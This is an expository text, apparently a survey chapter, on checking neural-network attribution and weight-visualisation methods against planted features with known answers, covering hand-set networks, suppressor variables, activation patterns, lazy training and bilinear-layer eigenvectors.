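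The procedure also works for text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels and changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in one class and to "a" in the other. Their network exceeded 97% accuracy, so it had to be using the articles. The network also had an attention mechanism, which computes a weight for each word. Some researchers treat these weights as a measure of importance. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, so a person who read the weights would not have noticed that the articles mattered.

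The guarantee weakens as $r$ rises, because the original features become more useful. Zhou and colleagues calculate that, for a nearly perfect classifier, the manipulation should receive at least $1.5 - r$ of the credit for accuracy when that credit is assigned by Shapley values, the rule on which SHAP is based. That is 100% at $r = 0.5$, 70% at $r = 0.8$ and 50% at $r = 1$. However, a network trained with $r = 0.5$, where the guarantee is strongest, has learned nothing about birds. Zhou and colleagues recommend such networks for a dry run, in which a developer trains a separate network that must use a known feature and checks that the method finds it before using the method on the network of interest.

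### Removing the feature and measuring the change

Label reassignment shows that a network depends on a region, but not how much each part of the region matters for a given image. The change in output when part $S_j$ is removed from image $x$, $f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$, measures that part's importance directly.

A planted feature is easy to remove because the designer can generate the same noise with and without it. In the 8×8 example, subtracting 1 from each of the four block pixels turns a class 1 image into an ordinary class 0 image. Suppose the network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(s - 2)$, where $s$ is the sum of the block pixels. For an image with $s = 5$, the output is 3. Removing the whole block lowers $s$ to 1 and the output to 0, so the block has an importance of 3. Removing the signal from only one pixel lowers the output to 2, so each pixel has an importance of 1. The importances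 of the four pixels therefore add up to 4, which is more than the block's importance of 3.

Redundant cues are a more serious problem. If a network outputs 1 whenever A or B is present, and both are present, removing either one leaves the output at 1. Both get an importance of zero, although removing them together would change the output to 0. Zhou and colleagues raise this objection to evaluations that remove features one after another. A researcher can also remove groups of parts, but six parts form 63 groups, and the 64 pixels of an 8×8 image form about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$.

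Removal can also produce an input unlike anything in the training data, which may itself change the output. To measure how much harm this does, Zhang and colleagues built a network whose correct attributions they knew and gave it extra channels that respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours. They ranked attribution methods by three common tests that alter pixels and observe the output, and compared these rankings with the true ranking. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 would mean the same order.

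| Test | Without the unpredictable channels | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

With the extra channels, the ranking from the insertion test was unrelated to the true one. Even without them, none of the three tests reproduced the true order.

The framework of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoids unfamiliar inputs by design. It builds on FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds with removable parts such as beaks and wings. The training images include birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak is nothing new to the network. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes. They also turned each silhouette into a time series by following its outline and recording the distance from the centre. For tables they used three inputs that take values from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/100, and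 removal meant lowering one input by a single step. The label depended on whether this sum exceeded 0.6:

$$0.5\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right) + 0.25\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right) + 0.125\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right)$$

Only the table experiment used an MLP, which had three layers of 128 neurons. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested nine methods, though not all on every kind of data. Some use the gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to each input. Others mask or vary the inputs and fit a simple model to the outputs. The table gives the average overlap between each method's scores and the measured importances, where 1 is a perfect match.

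| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables (MLP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP, window version | – | 0.424 | – |
| T-SHAP, region version | – | 0.386 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

The gradient's near-perfect score on the MLP is less impressive than it looks, because the answer key measures almost the same quantity. The key is the change in output after a step of 1/100, and the gradient is the change per unit for a very small step. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, KernelSHAP and LIME all compared the inputs with zero in this experiment, which can give a very different answer.

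Suppose a network has learned the sum itself and receives an input with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3 = 0.2$. Lowering $x_1$ by one step reduces the sum by about 0.00006, because the sine curve is flat there, while lowering $x_3$ by one step reduces it by about 0.0019. By this measure, $x_3$ is 30 times as important as $x_1$. But setting $x_1$ to zero reduces the sum by 0.5, while setting $x_3$ to zero reduces it by only 0.039, which makes $x_1$ 13 times as important as $x_3$. Both measurements are correct, so the lower scores of the four methods that used zero are weak evidence that they misdescribe the MLP.

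The silhouette results are harder to dismiss, since the intervention there removed whole parts of the bird and no method scored above 0.38. The methods' ranking still depended on the measure. LIME had the lowest overlap but scored 0.93 on how well its map separates relevant from irrelevant places, while the three gradient-based methods scored between 0.50 and 0.56, close to chance.

Intervention works at any level of accuracy, so the answer key for the time-series classifier is as valid as the MLP's, even though the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.63. However, the researcher has to decide what counts as removing a feature, and any ranking of methods depends on that decision. Training on incomplete inputs can also change what the network learns. If birds in the training data often lack beaks, learning the other parts helps the network classify them, so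 it may rely on more of the planted features than a network trained only on complete birds.

### Setting the weights by hand

A researcher who writes the weights knows what the network computes before running any method on it. Zhang and colleagues did this in AttributionLab, where the task is to name the most common of several foreground colours in an image. Their network detects each colour and counts its pixels. To detect a whole number $N$, for instance a particular level of red, it first checks whether the input $x$ is greater than $i$:

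$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x - i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - i - 1)\big)$$

For whole numbers this is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. The detector for $N$ is then $I_N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x))$. With $N = 5$, an input of 4 gives 0 − 0 = 0, an input of 5 gives 1 − 0 = 1, and an input of 6 gives 1 − 1 = 0. A pixel has the target colour if the red, green and blue detectors are all on, which the network computes as $\mathrm{ReLU}(I_R + I_G + I_B - 2)$. Later layers add up the results, so every foreground pixel matters equally. Pixels of the target colour count for the answer, and those of the other foreground colours count against it.

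Zhang and colleagues required a score of at least 0.5 on a measure that combines precision and recall. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, passed when they ignored the sign of its attributions but failed when they scored positive and negative attributions separately. It therefore found the relevant pixels but often labelled evidence for a colour as evidence against it, or vice versa. Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline image to the actual one, passed when the baseline was the true background colour, a dark grey with the value 20 in each channel, but failed with black, the usual default. On an ordinary photograph nobody knows the right baseline, so a researcher could not have told whether the baseline or the method was at fault.

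XAI-Units applies the same idea to tabular data. Lee and colleagues wrote small networks that each show one kind of behaviour, and also trained MLPs with three hidden layers of 100 neurons on the same data for comparison. Knowing the exact correct attributions helped them find a fault in a popular software library. In one network, some inputs add the same amount to the score of every class, which leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so these inputs should get no attribution. The library's version of DeepLIFT gave them large attributions, with a mean squared error of 62.9. When Lee and colleagues applied DeepLIFT to the class scores and added the normalisation that its inventors recommend, the error fell to zero.

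The comparison also shows how far results on hand-set networks carry over to trained ones. The table gives the mean squared error of two methods' attributions, and the last column gives the trained network's prediction error. Shapley value sampling estimates Shapley values by adding inputs in random orders.

| Behaviour | Integrated Gradients, hand-set | Integrated Gradients, trained | Shapley value sampling, hand-set | Shapley value sampling, trained | Prediction error, trained |
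|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| One input changes another's weight | 0.000 | 0.084 | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| One input cancels another | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.160 |

Results on the hand-set networks predicted those on the trained networks fairly well for Shapley value sampling, but were misleading for Integrated Gradients. When one input changes another's weight, Integrated Gradients looked perfect on the hand-set network but not on the trained one. With cancelling inputs, its error was almost three times as high on the hand-set network as on the trained one. The trained network's results on cancellation are uncertain, however, because its predictions were poor, so it may not have learned the function that the answer key describes.

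Lee and colleagues attribute the cancellation result to the hidden neurons. In the hand-set network, a cancelling input pushes the hidden neuron to zero, where its slope is also zero, so gradient-based methods assign no importance to either input. The researchers suspect that a trained network spreads the cancellation over several neurons, some of which stay active. The data may contribute too, because a cancelling input is always 0 or 1 in the dataset, but Integrated Gradients also evaluates the network at values in between, where training doesn't determine its output.

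Knowing all of a network's weights does not settle which attribution is correct. Suppose an input of 3 would normally add 3 to the output, but a second input cancels it, so the output is 0. Lee and colleagues remove the cancelling input first. The output rises to 3, so the cancelling input gets −3. Removing the other input then returns the output to 0, so that input gets 3. In the reverse order, neither removal would have changed the output, and both inputs would have got zero, which is what the gradient-based methods reported. The high error of these methods on the hand-set network therefore depends on the order Lee and colleagues chose, although that order has the advantage of showing that one input cancels the other.

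It is also unclear how closely hand-set networks resemble trained ones internally. Zhang and colleagues gave theirs 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, about the size of a small image network, but acknowledge that it does not fully resemble a trained network. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) compares hand-set and trained networks on a task simple enough to inspect completely. The input is a point $(x, y)$ with both coordinates between −3 and 3, and the network has to identify the point's quadrant.

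In Bleher's simplest design, an MLP with two hidden layers of four neurons, the first layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(-y)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(y)$. Each neuron in the second layer represents one quadrant. It adds the two first-layer neurons that are active in that quadrant and subtracts 1.25 times the other two. For the point (2, 1), the upper right neuron outputs 2 + 1 = 3, the lower right neuron outputs 2 − 1.25 = 0.75, and the other two output zero. This network classified all 1,000 test points correctly.

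A trained network of the same size was 99.7% accurate but learned a different first layer. Two of its four neurons depended mainly on one coordinate, and the other two mixed both. Bleher also designed a version with only three neurons in the first layer, all of which mix the coordinates. It was only 86.6% accurate, while a trained network of that size reached 99.9% with two neurons that depended mainly on one coordinate and one that mixed both. Setting weights by hand can therefore produce a network that performs worse than a trained one and also works differently inside.

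Bleher then counted relations between neurons. The method moves the input to switch off a neuron or group of neurons and records which other neurons change. The total, which includes the neurons themselves, was at most 23 for the hand-set networks. For the trained ones it ranged from 24 to 365, and for every quadrant it was higher than for the hand-set network of the same size. Untrained networks with random weights gave totals from 7 to 419, so the extra relations are not a sign of learning. But they make the trained networks harder to explain. Bleher could trace the recorded relations to the network's design in the hand-set networks, but not in the trained ones, because their logic was unknown.

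## What a picture of the weights shows

Once a researcher knows that a network uses the planted feature, the most direct way to look for it inside the network is to draw each first-layer neuron's weights as an image. In greyscale, a light pixel usually stands for a positive weight, so a brighter input pixel at that position raises the neuron's input. A dark pixel stands for a negative weight.

The colour scale affects what a person sees. The scikit-learn example draws all its pictures on one scale, which runs from half the lowest weight in the layer to half the highest. Weights beyond those limits appear as pure black or white. If the weights ran from −0.6 to 1.0, the scale would run from −0.3 to 0.5, and the middle grey would stand for 0.1 rather than zero. Setting equal limits on both sides of zero makes the middle grey stand for zero.

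A pixel's colour also shows its effect on the neuron, not on the label. The effect on the label depends on the sign of the neuron's output weight $v$, so the picture is incomplete without it. If $v$ is negative, a light pixel is evidence against the class.

### Two early tests with known answers

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, trained a network on two invented family trees, one English and one Italian, with 12 people each and identical structure. Together the trees contained 104 facts of the form "Victoria, husband, James". The network received the first two terms and had to name the third. It had one input for each of the 24 people and one for each of 12 relationships. The person inputs fed six neurons, the relationship inputs fed another six, and three more layers led to the answer. The inputs did not include a person's nationality,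 generation or branch of the family.

The researchers charted the weights from the 24 people to the six neurons. White rectangles showed positive weights, black ones showed negative weights, and larger rectangles showed larger weights. Each English person appeared directly above the matching Italian. One neuron mainly separated the English from the Italians. Most of the others did not encode nationality, so each person's weights to them were nearly the same as those of their counterpart in the other tree. Another neuron encoded generation, with an intermediate value for the middle generation, and another encoded the branch of the family.

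This chart is easier to read than a picture of the weights in an image network because only one person's input is on at a time, so each weight is that person's whole effect on the neuron. In an image, dozens of pixels affect the neuron together.

None of the six neurons encoded a person's sex. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) calls this initially surprising. It is probably because the relationship already determines the sex of the answer, since an aunt is always female. One of the six relationship neurons was devoted entirely to predicting the sex of the answer. Someone who expected the chart to show every obvious property of the family trees would therefore have been wrong.

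Hinton also tested the network on four facts it had not seen in training. It got all four right in one run and three in another. With 24 possible answers, these results are unlikely to be luck, so the network had learned something about the structure of the trees. The test does not confirm what each neuron does. Confirming that would require changing the neurons one at a time.

Rumelhart and colleagues also planted a rule in strings of six bits: the output should be on when the string is symmetrical about its middle. A network with two hidden neurons learned this, and one of the neurons had the weights

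$$(14.2,\ -3.6,\ 7.2,\ -7.2,\ 3.6,\ -14.2)$$

The other neuron had almost exactly the opposite weights. In a symmetrical string, mirror-image bits cancel, so both neurons receive zero. The three weight sizes are roughly in the ratio 4:1:2, so mismatches in different pairs can never cancel each other, and any asymmetry turns on one of the neurons. A person can read this mechanism from the weights. But all three pairs matter equally under the rule, while someone who judged importance by the size of the weights would conclude that the outer bits matter four times as much as the second and fifth.

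*自己組織化神経回路モデル (3)* (伊達, 2005) describes a 1990 experiment in which Földiák trained a network on 8×8 images made of bars. There were 16 possible bars, eight horizontal and eight vertical, and each appeared in an image independently with a probability of 1/8. The network had 16 output neurons and received no labels. Földiák recorded the weights at the start and after 400, 800 and 1,200 steps. By step 1,200, the neurons had become detectors of individual bars.

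The learning rule explains why these pictures look so much like the planted bars. Whenever output neuron $i$ is active, its weight on pixel $j$ moves a little towards the current value of that pixel:

$$\Delta q_{ij} = \beta\, y_i\,(x_j - q_{ij})$$

Each weight settles at the average value of its pixel over the images that activate the neuron. If the neuron is active exactly when its bar is present, the weights on the bar are 1. Any other pixel is on if at least one of the two bars that cross there is present, which happens with probability $1 - (7/8)^2$, so its weight is about 0.23. A picture of the weights therefore shows a bright bar on a dim background. Connections between the output neurons make them less likely to be active together, so they learn different bars.

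Later users of the bars test replaced judgement by eye with a rule. They counted a bar as found if its total weight was at least twice that of any other row or column and none of its pixels had a weight below the neuron's average positive weight. The average image just described passes, since its bar has a total of 8 and any other line has at most 2.6. In tests with 32 neurons for the 16 bars, some algorithms learned the same bar several times or learned bars with missing pixels.

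Földiák's weights are average images because of the learning rule. A network that learns labels by gradient descent doesn't use that rule, so its weights don't have to resemble anything in the data.

### When the weights match the planted shape

For a linear classifier, it is possible to calculate exactly what the picture should look like. Suppose the images in each class have Gaussian noise with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which lists how strongly each pair of pixels varies together, and the class averages $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ differ by $\delta$. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

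$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu_0) - \tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu_1)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu_1) = \delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}x + \text{constant}$$

The terms that are quadratic in $x$ cancel, which leaves a weighted sum of the pixels. The best weights are therefore proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$.

If the noise is independent and equally strong in every pixel, $\Sigma^{-1}$ only rescales $\delta$, and the picture shows the planted shape. If the noise is independent but its strength varies between pixels, each weight is $\delta_i/\sigma_i^2$. A pixel with twice the noise gets a quarter of the weight, so the shape stays in the right place but looks patchy.

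Correlated noise changes the picture much more. Take two pixels, A and B, whose noise has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Pixel A is brighter by 1 in class 1, and B has no signal at all. Then

$$\Sigma^{-1}\delta = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.9\\ -0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0\end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix}1\\ -0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

The blank pixel, B, is a suppressor variable, and its weight is almost as large as that of the planted pixel, A. The best estimate of the noise in A is 0.9 times the value of B. Subtracting this estimate reduces the variance of the noise from 1 to 0.19, which raises the accuracy ceiling from 69.1% to 87.4%.

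For instance, suppose both pixels have the value 1.5. The image looks like class 1 from A alone, because 1.5 is well above the halfway point of 0.5. But B's value means the noise is probably high in both pixels. The sum $1.5 - 0.9 \times 1.5$ is only 0.15, so the best answer is class 0.

The size of the effect depends on the correlation. At a correlation of 0.1, B would get a weight of −0.1, which a person would hardly notice in the picture, and would raise the ceiling by only about 0.1 percentage points.

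The weights can also be misleading about pixels that do carry a signal. If B is brighter by 0.9 in class 1 and the correlation is still 0.9, the best weight on B is exactly zero, although B alone would give 67% accuracy. If B is brighter by 0.5, its best weight is negative, so the picture shows a dark pixel where class 1 is brighter.

In a larger image, these effects can turn one shape into another. The table shows a row of eight pixels with a planted bar four pixels long. The noise has a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring pixels, 0.81 between pixels two apart, and so on.

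| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted difference | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Best weights, rescaled | 0 | −0.9 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.91 | −0.9 | 0 |

In the weights, the solid bar appears as a pair of edges. The best classifier compares each end of the bar with the blank pixel next to it, because neighbouring pixels share most of their noise. This raises the highest achievable accuracy from 70.5%, using only the four bar pixels, to 94.0%. A person who saw these weights would probably say that the network detects edges, which is a good description of what it does even though the designer planted a solid bar.

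### Recovering the planted shape with the covariance

Brain researchers face the same problem when they train a linear classifier on brain recordings and use its weights to find out where a mental process takes place. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, recommend converting the weights into an "activation pattern" for this purpose. For a classifier with one output, the pattern is

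$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\mathrm{Var}(w^\top x)}$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of the data from both classes together. Each entry measures how strongly a pixel varies with the classifier's output. In the two-pixel example with equally common classes, the difference between the classes adds 0.25 to the variance of A, so

$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix}1.25 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ -0.9\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.44\\ 0\end{pmatrix}$$

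The blank pixel disappears. The same correction turns the pair of edges in the table back into a solid bar.

The raw weights show how the output would change if one pixel changed and the others stayed the same. The corrected picture shows which pixels vary with the output in the data. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue, who would need the corrected picture to find where a function originates. Someone building a brain–computer interface for a paralysed patient would use the raw weights, because the interface has to extract the signal accurately.

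The answer key determines which picture a test counts as correct. Clark and colleagues require an important input to have a statistical association with the label, so they treat importance given to a pure suppressor as an error. They also report that methods based on activation patterns gave the best explanations in the earlier linear experiments of Wilming and colleagues. This is expected because those experiments used the planted pattern as the answer key, and the correction recovers that pattern from a good linear classifier. But if the answer key is the model ground truth, the weight of −0.9 on pixel B is correct, because changing B changes the output.

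The correction also works only when the weights are close to the best ones. Suppose a classifier has the weights (1, 0), so it ignores B. Its raw picture accurately shows both the network and the planted feature. Multiplying by $\Sigma_x$ gives (1.25, 0.9), which wrongly adds a bright pixel at B. For the same reason, correcting an untrained network's random weights blurs them wherever the noise is smooth, which can produce blobs that look like real features. Researchers who use the correction should therefore also try it on an untrained copy.

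### Pictures of hidden neurons

Each hidden neuron in an MLP has its own picture, and networks with different sets of pictures can compute exactly the same function. The order of the neurons is arbitrary, because swapping two neurons along with their output weights doesn't change the function. Neuron 5 in one training run therefore has no particular relation to neuron 5 in another, and a researcher comparing runs has to match up similar pictures first.

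The brightness of a picture is also partly arbitrary, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha z) = \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $\alpha$. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and its constant by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged but makes the neuron's picture ten times as strong. On a shared colour scale, the other neurons' pictures would fade to grey. Multiplying each picture by the neuron's output weight before drawing it removes this ambiguity and also gives every pixel the right sign.

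Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly after each training step, acts like a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, so it favours one particular scale. If we ignore the neuron's constant, this penalty is smallest when the squares of the incoming weights add up to the square of the output weight.

A planted feature may also be spread over several neurons. If one neuron has a weight of 1 on each of the top two pixels of a 2×2 block and another has a weight of 1 on each of the bottom two, neither neuron's picture shows the whole block. When both neurons are active and have equal output weights, their combined output responds equally to all four pixels.

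Hinton observed that weight decay sometimes has a related effect, in which two neurons develop very similar weights, each about half as large as a single neuron would need. This lowers the penalty because $(0.5w)^2 + (0.5w)^2$ is only half of $w^2$. Two copies have no such advantage in a ReLU network with decay on the output weights as well. Replacing one neuron by two copies, with all incoming and outgoing weights divided by $\sqrt{2}$, leaves both the function and the penalty unchanged. A researcher who finds the same shape in five pictures therefore can't conclude that the network contains five features, or that this shape matters more than one that appears once.

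### Random weights that training leaves in place

Training starts from random weights, and whatever it doesn't change remains in the final picture. For one training image, the gradient for neuron $j$'s weight on pixel $i$ is $g_j x_i$, where $g_j$ depends on the neuron and $x_i$ is the pixel's value. If a pixel is zero in every image, as in the corners of MNIST images, the gradient for its weights is always zero. Without weight decay, the picture shows those weights' random starting values.

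Rumelhart and colleagues used weight decay to make their family-tree chart easier to interpret. After each of the 1,500 updates, they reduced every weight by 0.2%. Decay alone would shrink a starting weight to $0.998^{1500}$, or about 5%, of its original size. The starting weights were between −0.3 and 0.3, so at most 0.015 of the random value would remain. By the end of training, a weight's size indicated how much it helped reduce the error. According to Hinton, the network without decay reached negligible error after 573 updates, but a chart drawn at that point could still have contained the starting noise at full strength.

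High accuracy doesn't guarantee a clean picture of the weights. The scikit-learn network classified 95.3% of its test digits correctly after only eight passes through the data, though longer training would have made its pictures cleaner.

Gaussian noise images have no blank pixels, so useless weights add noise to the output, as in the earlier 8×8 example. Gradient descent tends to shrink these weights. In a wide network, however, the random parts of different neurons largely cancel in the output, so removing them improves the predictions much less, and they can last far longer in training.

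A very wide network can even learn the whole task while its first-layer weights barely move, which researchers call lazy training. Suppose there are $m$ hidden neurons and the output is

$$y = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\sum_{j=1}^{m} v_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j^\top x)$$

where each $v_j$ is 1 or −1 at random. For 8×8 images, let the starting weights have a standard deviation of 1/8. Now suppose that training changes each neuron's weights on the planted block by $2v_j/\sqrt{m}$. The two factors of $v_j$ cancel, so all the active neurons push the output in the same direction. About half the neurons are active on any image, so the total change in the output is

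$$\frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{m}{2}\cdot 2s = s$$

where $s$ is the sum of the block pixels. The network has learned to respond to the whole block, whatever its width. But the change in each weight is 0.2 with 100 neurons, 0.02 with 10,000 and 0.002 with a million. Against starting weights of about 0.125, the block might be faintly visible in the narrowest network, and it would be invisible in the other two.

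The planted feature is still in the weights, and the researcher can make it visible in two ways. If the researcher saved the starting weights, subtracting them leaves a picture of what training changed. Otherwise, the researcher can multiply each neuron's picture by $v_j$ and average the results. The block then has a value of $2/\sqrt{m}$ and the remaining noise has a standard deviation of $0.125/\sqrt{m}$, so the block is 16 times the noise's standard deviation at any width. Averaging works here because every neuron learned the same feature. It would blur together features that different neurons had learned separately.

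A designer who wants readable pictures can make lazy training less likely by dividing the sum in the formula by $m$ instead of $\sqrt{m}$. Each weight would then have to change by about 2 at any width, which would be obvious in every picture. This estimate is rough, because changes that large also alter which neurons are active.

How far the weights must move also depends on the task. When they hardly move, a network behaves like a weighted sum of fixed functions, one for each parameter. An MLP with 50 inputs and 100 hidden neurons has 5,201 parameters. There are 230,300 parities of four bits out of 50, all uncorrelated, so the fixed functions can account for at most 2.3% of the label's variance, averaged over these parities. If an MLP of this size learns such parities reliably, its weights must have moved far from their initial values.

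### How training aligns weights with planted features

Even when the weights do move, they need not move towards one planted feature per neuron. Cornacchia and Massoulié analyse this for their model in which each hidden bit $s_i$ reaches the network through its own cluster of noisy inputs. They start with small output weights and take a single gradient step on the first layer. They prove that this step moves each neuron's weights towards a random mixture of the planted clusters, so that the neuron responds to approximately

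$$u(s) = \alpha_1 s_1 + \alpha_2 s_2 + \dots + \alpha_N s_N$$

Each $\alpha_i$ depends on the cluster's share of the total signal, on the labelling rule and on the neuron's random starting weights. A typical picture would therefore show all the planted clusters on top of one another, with strengths that vary from neuron to neuron.

Such mixtures are enough to solve the task. Suppose the label is the product of two hidden bits, and a neuron's strengths are 0.8 and −0.5. Then $u$ is ±0.3 if the bits are equal and ±1.3 if they differ. Every combination gives a different value, so neurons with different thresholds can separate the two classes. A neuron with strengths of 0.8 and 0 would have a cleaner picture but would be less useful, because $u$ would not depend on the second bit.

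A person looking at one of these pictures might mistake two clusters for a single feature with two parts. Comparing neurons can correct this, because pixels in the same cluster keep the same relative weights in every neuron, while the balance between clusters varies. The researcher can therefore recover the clusters by grouping pixels whose weights rise and fall together across neurons.

The proof covers an artificial form of training, in which Cornacchia and Massoulié freeze the first layer after its single step and train only the output weights. Their main theorem also uses a polynomial in place of ReLU. Their experiments used ordinary training and 1,000 ReLU neurons, but measured how many examples the network needed, not what its weights looked like. Bleher's small trained networks are consistent with the result, since some of their neurons mixed both coordinates. In the family-tree network,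 by contrast, several neurons each lined up with a single property, but that network was trained for a long time with weight decay and had only six neurons to describe 24 people.

### Later layers

A neuron in the second layer has weights on first-layer neurons instead of pixels. The first-layer neurons have no positions in the image and their order is arbitrary, so the weights have no natural layout as a picture. In the family-tree papers, the weight charts cover only the neurons connected directly to the inputs. For the other layers, the papers show how active each neuron is on an example.

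One workaround is to multiply the weight matrices of successive layers, which gives every later neuron a weight on each pixel. This would be exact if there were no nonlinear function between the layers, but with one it can fail completely, as it does in the symmetry network of Rumelhart and colleagues. The two hidden neurons in that network have opposite weights on the six bits, and both have the same negative weight on the output. Their contributions cancel when the matrices are multiplied, so the picture for the output neuron is almost blank, although the output depends on every bit. The contributions don't cancel in the actual network because the two hidden neurons are never both strongly active on the same string.

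For a ReLU network, a researcher can avoid this error by adding up only the neurons that are active on a particular image. The resulting picture is exact for that image but may change for an image that activates different neurons. A single picture that holds for all images requires a network whose nonlinear step can be combined with the weights algebraically.

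## Reading nonlinear features from the weights

A bilinear layer has this property because it multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs where an ordinary MLP would apply ReLU. ReLU networks need other approaches, such as comparing the signs of weights across neurons or splitting the weight matrices into parts that the network uses on different inputs. Researchers have tried all of these on small networks whose correct interpretation they thought they knew, but for one network that interpretation turned out to be wrong.

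### Bilinear layers

The hidden activations of a bilinear layer are

$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Hidden neuron $a$ therefore computes $(w_a^\top x)(v_a^\top x)$, where $w_a$ and $v_a$ are its rows in the two matrices. If an output has weight $u_a$ on each neuron, it equals

$$\sum_a u_a (w_a^\top x)(v_a^\top x) = x^\top Q x, \qquad Q = \sum_a u_a w_a v_a^\top$$

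The entry $Q_{ij}$ is the weight on the product $x_i x_j$. Averaging $Q_{ij}$ and $Q_{ji}$ doesn't change the output, so we can treat $Q$ as symmetric. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, then split it into perpendicular eigenvectors $q_k$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_k$:

$$x^\top Q x = \sum_k \lambda_k (q_k^\top x)^2$$

Each eigenvector has one entry per input, so a researcher can draw it as an image. The dot product of the input and the eigenvector is squared, so an eigenvector and its negative are equivalent, and only the sign of the eigenvalue determines whether a match raises or lowers the output.

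XOR, the parity of two bits, is the simplest nonlinear example. If the bits are −1 or 1, the output should be $x_1x_2$, which one hidden neuron can compute with $w = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0, 1)$. Then

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1/2\\ 1/2 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvectors are $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, with eigenvalue 1/2, and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, with eigenvalue −1/2, so the output is

$$x_1x_2 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2 - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2$$

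The first term is 1 when the bits are equal and 0 otherwise, and the second subtracts 1 when they differ. Together, the two eigenvectors represent the rule exactly, although neither is one of the bits the designer planted. A researcher who scored each eigenvector by its cosine similarity to the nearest planted bit would give both only 0.71.

The eigenvectors can also differ between networks that solve XOR perfectly. Changing the diagonal of $Q$ to 3/8 and −3/8 adds $\frac{3}{8}(x_1^2 - x_2^2)$ to the output, which is zero when the bits are ±1. But the eigenvectors become $(2,1)/\sqrt5$ and $(1,-2)/\sqrt5$, which wrongly suggest that the bits play different roles. Weight decay discourages this change because the altered matrix needs larger weights. Noise in the training inputs also discourages it, because the squares then vary and the extra term causes errors.

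A single bilinear layer can't learn every rule. Without biases, it gives the same output for $x$ and $-x$, but flipping all three input bits in a three-bit parity task changes the label, so its accuracy on that task is exactly 50%.

Pearce and colleagues tested the method on a task from a public challenge Stephen Casper set in 2023. An MNIST image is labeled "true" if it is similar to either one particular image of a 1 or the negative of that image. The method doesn't work on the challenge's original network, so they trained a bilinear one on the same task. Its "true" output minus its "false" output had one large positive eigenvalue, and the corresponding eigenvector looked like the target image.

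One eigenvector can detect both the target image and its negative. With brightness from 0 to 1, the negative of a target $t$ is $1 - t$. If the entries of an eigenvector $q$ add up to zero, then $q^\top(1-t) = -q^\top t$, and squaring removes the minus sign. The network also needed biases to set the similarity threshold. The other eigenvectors had eigenvalues near zero and seemed to fit quirks of the training images. They disappeared with stronger regularisation (techniques such as weight decay that discourage overfitting).

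This is a clear success, though Pearce and colleagues judged the match by eye and knew the target. For ordinary MNIST classification, there were no known correct features to compare against. The first two positive eigenvectors for the digit 5 showed its top stroke in different positions, and the next two showed its bottom segment. Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues were large, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The top eigenvectors from different training runs had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

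Without regularisation, some eigenvectors had large weights on isolated pixels near the edge of the image. To check whether these pixels affected the network, Pearce and colleagues used the eigenvectors to construct a pattern, restricted it to edge pixels that are active in less than 1% of images, and added it to the digits. The network then misclassified many of the digits as the one the pattern was built for, so the large edge weights accurately reflected what the network had learned.

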